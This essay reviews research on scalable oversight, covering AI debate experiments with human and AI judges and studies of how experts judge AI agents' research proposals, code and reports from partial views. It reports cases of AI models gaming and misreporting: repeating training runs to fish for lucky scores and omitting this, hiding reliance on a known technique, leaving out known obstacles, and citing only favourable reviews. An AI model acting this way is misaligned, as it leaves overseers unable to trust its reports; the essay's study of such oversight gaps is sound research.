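Suppose that a story follows Ilse, who keeps a lighthouse, and the question is why she leaves. The wrong answer is that a storm frightened her. The right one is that the company dismissed her. An adviser defending the wrong answer quotes a sentence from the last chapter:

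"She had not slept since the storm, and by dawn her bags were packed."

The quotation is genuine, and a judge who asks for more evidence will get another line about the storm. An opponent can reply with a sentence from forty pages earlier:

"The company's letter gave her until Friday to hand over the keys."

The judge now has a fact that the storm doesn't explain. Without the opponent, the judge would have had to think to ask whether such a letter existed. Even then, an adviser who said there was nothing relevant might be honest or hiding the letter.

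Khan and colleagues reviewed all 161 wrong judgements in their experiment. In 74% of those involving a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser. Michael and colleagues found the same failure in 52% of such mistakes. It would presumably be more common with more skilful advisers. When Khan and colleagues made single advisers more persuasive, an AI judge became less accurate, but it became more accurate when they made debaters more persuasive.

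An opponent helps the judge only if they find the right quotation. In 67% of the wrong judgements after debates in Khan's experiment, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. A better debater could avoid that mistake. But in 26% of the wrong judgements the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation, and in 14% it depended on large inferences from the text. These percentages overlap because one judgement could have several causes.

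Ilse's story could easily be like that if there were no letter. Suppose the company's engineers instead visit four times over two hundred pages, each time installing another part of the machine that will replace her, and nobody ever mentions dismissal. Each visit on its own looks like routine maintenance. The opponent would have to quote all four and explain how they fit together, while the adviser needs only one sentence about the storm. The judge would then rely on the opponent's summary, which the software can't check.

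Sometimes the decisive passage is short but the judge doesn't understand it. The letter might be in legal language that a layperson wouldn't recognise as a dismissal. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges overlooked a clear argument for the right answer in 38% of the debates they got wrong, though the stories needed no special knowledge. In 25% of those debates, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues warn that on harder questions both sides' best arguments may be too complex for the judge, leaving the debate undecided.

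### Other tasks and better advisers

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried nine kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and questions about images. Only three involved a text hidden from the judge. All the judges were AI models, most weaker than the debaters, so the results may not carry over to people.

Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task. Compared with no help, debate was clearly useful only when the text was hidden from the judge, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. On the other tasks it brought little or no improvement. When a judge and a debater have the same information, the debater can offer only reasoning, which the judge must be able to follow. On the hidden-text tasks, judges did best when the researchers gave them the text.

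In these experiments the single adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. This is a harsh test, since a good AI system would be right more often, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right for 88% of the hidden-text questions. On those questions, the judges scored higher with the adviser alone than when an opponent argued back, but they also accepted more of the adviser's wrong answers. The opponent helped them catch errors but also made them doubt some correct answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews research that found a similar trade-off in people. Those who see explanations for competing answers rely less on an AI system when it is wrong, but also reject more of its correct advice.

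Kenton's AI judges did as well after one round of debate as after three. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later report on AI judges of code and logic, found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message.

### People judging newer debates

Since 2025 several teams have tested debates on topics about which judges may already hold an opinion, unlike the obscure science-fiction stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources supplied by the researchers. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single adviser, which was again wrong about half the time.

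That small drop conceals two large effects. Combining the results for different starting opinions, judges went from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right, and from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. About half of the judges who had started with the right answer gave it up after a wrong adviser argued against it. If an adviser is right in a share p of cases, and judges trust it as much as these judges did, their accuracy will be

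0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This reaches 70%, the score after debates, when the adviser is right about 70% of the time. A judge who accepted every answer from that adviser would score the same. With a more reliable adviser, a judge might get more answers right without a debate, but would have little protection against the adviser's wrong answers.

Other evidence suggests that people find it hard to tell when a single AI adviser is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked with an AI system that argued for a true or a false answer. It persuaded people who were unsure equally often of true and false answers, and did worse with false ones only when people were already confident of the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong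 answers more convincing. In an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people and a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the people began with a false general belief about the topic. No text was hidden from the judges, but they knew less than the model. Their accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser.

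The increase is less impressive because the judges started below chance. Tossing a coin for their second answer would have raised their score to about 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, too few for 57.6% to be reliably better than guessing. Voting in small groups, with answers weighted by confidence, produced a stronger result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing.

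The table compares final accuracy in the experiments that tested people with both arrangements.

| Study and debaters | After a debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

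Apart from the early test with GPT-4, debate led by about 9 or 10 percentage points each time, although in Carro's study a gap of that size could be chance. The scores themselves varied much more, and were highest when the answer lay in one short text and judges could rely on checked quotations. The questions and the judges changed along with the models, so the lower scores in the newer studies don't show that newer models are harder to judge.

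Judges can also score poorly when the story is hidden from them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to name the culprit in a detective story they had not read, after two AI debaters had each accused a different suspect. The researchers told the debaters not to invent facts. Judges were right 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second, an average of about 52%, barely better than guessing. The choice of suspects may be one reason. The wrong suspect was always the innocent character whom readers of the full story had accused most often, so even with the whole text, many people would have answered wrongly.

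Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

The researchers also varied how one side argued while leaving the facts of the story unchanged. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. They had kept only versions that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style might matter less. Only 30% of people correctly identified the side with the altered style, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

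Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive or opportunity. Looking for physical evidence may be a useful habit, or such evidence may just have pointed to the culprit in these four stories. Liu and colleagues did not test whether telling judges to look for it would make them more accurate.

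## AI research and professional work reviewed in part

AI agents can now work on a research project or an office task for days. Checking everything they produce takes a lot of expert time, so people may judge the work from a proposal, a test score or the agent's own summary. Several studies have compared such judgements with what experts concluded after seeing more of the work. None gave the same work to untrained reviewers, so the studies provide evidence about what experts miss but not about how much more novices would miss.

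### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts can tell from a proposal how good a research project will turn out to be. In an earlier experiment, 79 reviewers had scored proposals for new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers had written some, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the others, but the reviewers didn't know which were which.

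Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper about the results. A panel of 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

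| Score | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures when they were proposals. They scored lower on all four as finished projects, but these differences were not significant when each project counted once. Between the two stages, the AI ideas lost significantly more points than the human ideas on every measure. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers overrated the AI proposals relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

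The proposal scores were also a poor guide to individual projects. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the project was carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and 0.6. Disagreement among the four or five reviewers of each finished project would also have weakened the measured correlations. Surgeons' ratings of clips predicted their ratings of whole operations much better, but those clips came from operations that had already happened, whereas a proposal contains no results.

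Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the experiments had shown any. They also noticed weaknesses that the proposal reviewers had hardly mentioned, such as missing comparisons with stronger methods and heavy computing requirements. One AI proposal had called for a dataset that turned out not to exist.

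Some AI proposals called for more work than anyone was likely to do. Six included evaluations by human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. They made no such change to the human ideas. One reviewer had singled out the use of native speakers as a possible major contribution. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the main result, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of that result.

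The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because the methods had stayed the same. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily in a finished paper, or poor results may have lowered their opinion of everything else.

The AI proposals' early lead was too large to come from random disagreement among reviewers. The reviewers seem to have shared an error in the AI's favour, which a larger panel would not have removed. Newer models may write better proposals, and all these ideas were about prompting. But the human ideas' scores also predicted little about how those ideas turned out, so some of the difficulty comes from judging a plan before anyone has tried it.

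### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests also give only a partial view of a program, because they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI model proposes a change to the code, called a pull request (PR), and the problem counts as solved if the change passes automated tests.

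METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench test results with the judgments of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 changes by five models and 47 changes by people, without telling them who had written each one. The projects had already accepted all 47 of the changes written by people.

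The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose changes were as acceptable as the human ones would score 100%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

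Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke another part of the program or didn't solve the original problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of what the tests had suggested. The maintainers' fussiness about final details therefore can't explain most of the gap.

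These figures may not apply to current models, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally run, and may have recognised some of the human-written changes.

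Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 problems.

### Benchmark scores and graded work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own employees' work. Its October 2026 test used six models and 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each score is the share of a rubric that the work satisfied, and 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over.

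*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November test and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Someone who saw only the index would have had no reason to expect a 17-point difference when staff graded the work by hand. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

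The size of that difference is uncertain because the average covers only 11 tasks, so a 50-point difference on one task would move the average by about 4.5 points. The index may also be better at separating strong models from much weaker ones than at separating two leading models.

Work can score 65% without any of it being ready to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes the October test, the leading models also scored 65%, yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models may have satisfied the easier items on the rubric and failed the most important ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

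One of these failures would be very hard to find from an excerpt. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The result would have seemed plausible to a reader who saw only the findings. To discover the mistake, the reader would have had to compare the result with the experiment's settings and know that such a limit can cut a model off before it answers.

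Other failures were obvious at a glance. Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into a graph that it communicated little, while an Epoch designer made a simple, clean one. A reviewer could see that Fable 5.1's graph was cluttered without looking at the rest of the work.

### What a write-up leaves out

Even a reviewer who reads a whole report sees only part of the work, because the author decides what goes into it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch experiment in which two models had to invent a technique for training AI. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

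GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

The models' write-ups gave a more favourable picture. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

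Both write-ups also described the new techniques in detail, although those techniques did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a careful expert could have read every sentence without finding a false one. The researchers found the problem because they had the models' transcripts and checked the results themselves.

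A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher on the same task. Its training data had probably included the human paper, and it built its method on a partial version of the technique it was supposed to match. Its submission didn't mention this, although the model had searched the starting code for the technique's name. A reviewer who knew the paper might have recognised the idea, but someone outside the field would probably have thought the model invented it.

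### Papers reviewed by people who had answered the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. On a six-point scale, the original authors gave one of the agents' papers a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

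Parts of the work were good. The agents completed all the programming, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault. The literature reviews impressed the authors, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. A specialist who had seen only the code or the early plans could easily have expected a much better paper.

The main weakness was the step from the experiments to the conclusions. In one project, an agent tested a few signals from inside an AI model, found none useful, and concluded that no such signal would be. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Each experiment and the conclusion might look reasonable alone, so a reader has to see both to notice how little evidence supports the claim.

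David Africa, who co-wrote the other original paper, found the agent's prose so dense and heavily hedged that it often hid what the agent had done. A reviewer could probably have noticed the poor writing on almost any page.

The authors knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. There were also only two papers. But AI reviewers, which the agents consulted during the project, raised many of the same objections. These reviewers differed from the human experts mainly in emphasis, listing the most damaging faults among many minor ones. The agents treated all the faults as about equally serious and added caveats when they needed to rethink the research. A novice with the same list might have the same trouble, since noticing a fault is easier than knowing whether it ruins the paper.

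This evidence doesn't show that the AI reviews were accurate. The reviewer built into the agents' system never recommended accepting either paper, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors because ordinary peer review is often shallow. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Developers can also submit many AI papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will be accepted.

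Unlike the agents in Epoch's experiment, those in this study did not seem to inflate their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign of it in the code or the records of the runs, and the agents had dropped several attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Epoch had asked its agents for the highest possible score, which may have encouraged them to exploit chance.

### The chance of finding an error

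A simple calculation shows how much reading only a few pages can matter. Suppose a 40-page report contains one serious error, visible on a single page, and a reviewer reads four pages chosen at random. Suppose also, hypothetically, that an expert notices 90% of the errors on the pages they read and a novice notices 30%.

The four pages include the faulty one 10% of the time. The expert therefore finds the error in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases, and the novice in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. If a report of n pages contains m errors, each equally likely to be on any page, and the reviewer reads k pages and notices a share d of the errors there, the chance of finding at least one is

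1 − (1 − kd/n)^m

With five errors, this comes to about 38% for the expert and 14% for the novice.

| What the reviewer reads | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Four random pages, one error | 9% | 3% |
| Four random pages, five errors | 38% | 14% |
| All 40 pages, one error | 90% | 30% |
| Four random pages, a fault on every page | over 99% | 76% |

An expert's lead over a novice in the chance of catching a single error falls from 60 percentage points to 6 when both read four pages of a report instead of all forty. The lead shrinks because the expert has lost most of the opportunity to use their skill, not because the novice has improved. The expert would have to read 14 random pages to do better than a novice who read the whole report.

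The last row assumes that the same kind of fault, such as unclear writing, appears on every page and that reviewers have a fresh chance to notice it each time. Four pages are then enough for the expert and usually enough for the novice. But the novice's 76% may be too high, because someone who doesn't recognise a fault on the first page may not recognise it on the next three either. Their chance would then stay near 30%.

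Average quality is also fairly easy to estimate when it is spread evenly. Suppose a careful reader would score each page of a report from 1 to 10, and the scores have a standard deviation of one point. The average of four random pages will typically be within about half a point of the average for the whole report. That is accurate enough to recognise competent prose, but it reveals almost nothing about whether a particular calculation is wrong, because a 40-page report can be well written throughout and still have a fatal mistake on one page.

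The calculation overestimates the reviewer's chances of finding an error in some cases. If an error shows only when two particular pages are compared, like the missing answers in GPT-6 Astra's experiment, four random pages include both less than 1% of the time. If the report omits the crucial fact, as Sol's did with its repeated runs, the reviewer can't find it on any page. An expert who would notice 90% of errors when reading the whole report might also notice fewer on isolated pages, without the definitions and methods that come before them.

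Random pages are much more useful for assessing a system that writes many reports. If each of 30 reports has one serious error and an expert reads four pages of each, the expert has about a 94% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 60% for a novice. The expert would then have good reason to distrust the system, but would still have missed the errors in most of the reports.

### Who chooses the pages

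A reviewer can do better than reading random pages by looking where errors are likely. An expert might start with the settings of an experiment or the table behind the main claim. If this raised the chance of reading the faulty page from 10% to 50%, the expert would find the error 45% of the time. A novice who didn't know where to look would still find it 3% of the time. Letting reviewers choose could widen the gap between experts and novices, which random pages had narrowed. Experts chose the clips for the laypeople who checked gallbladder operations.

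Reviewers who choose what to read look where they expect problems, so they may miss an error in a section that everyone considers routine. Random selection can pick any page of the report, and an author who doesn't know which pages will be checked can't prepare those pages specially.

The result is least predictable when the AI system chooses what the reviewer reads. If the system has identified the error and points to it, the expert in the illustration finds it 90% of the time and the novice 30%, as if they had read the whole report. If the system has identified the error but does not disclose it, neither finds it. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. In Kirgis's study, both agents cited reviews selectively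 in their final reports, using the favourable verdict of one AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools had been much more critical.

An AI system may also choose the wrong pages to show without hiding anything. GPT-6 Astra evidently didn't realise that its output limit had caused the missing answers. If it had been asked for its most important pages, it might well have included the false finding and left out the settings that explained it. Asking for the weakest pages might not help much either, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

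A second AI system arguing against the first could look for pages the first had left out, as the opposing debaters did with the hidden stories. But it would need the transcripts and data as well as the report. An opponent able to quote only from Sol's write-up could not have shown that the model had repeated its runs.
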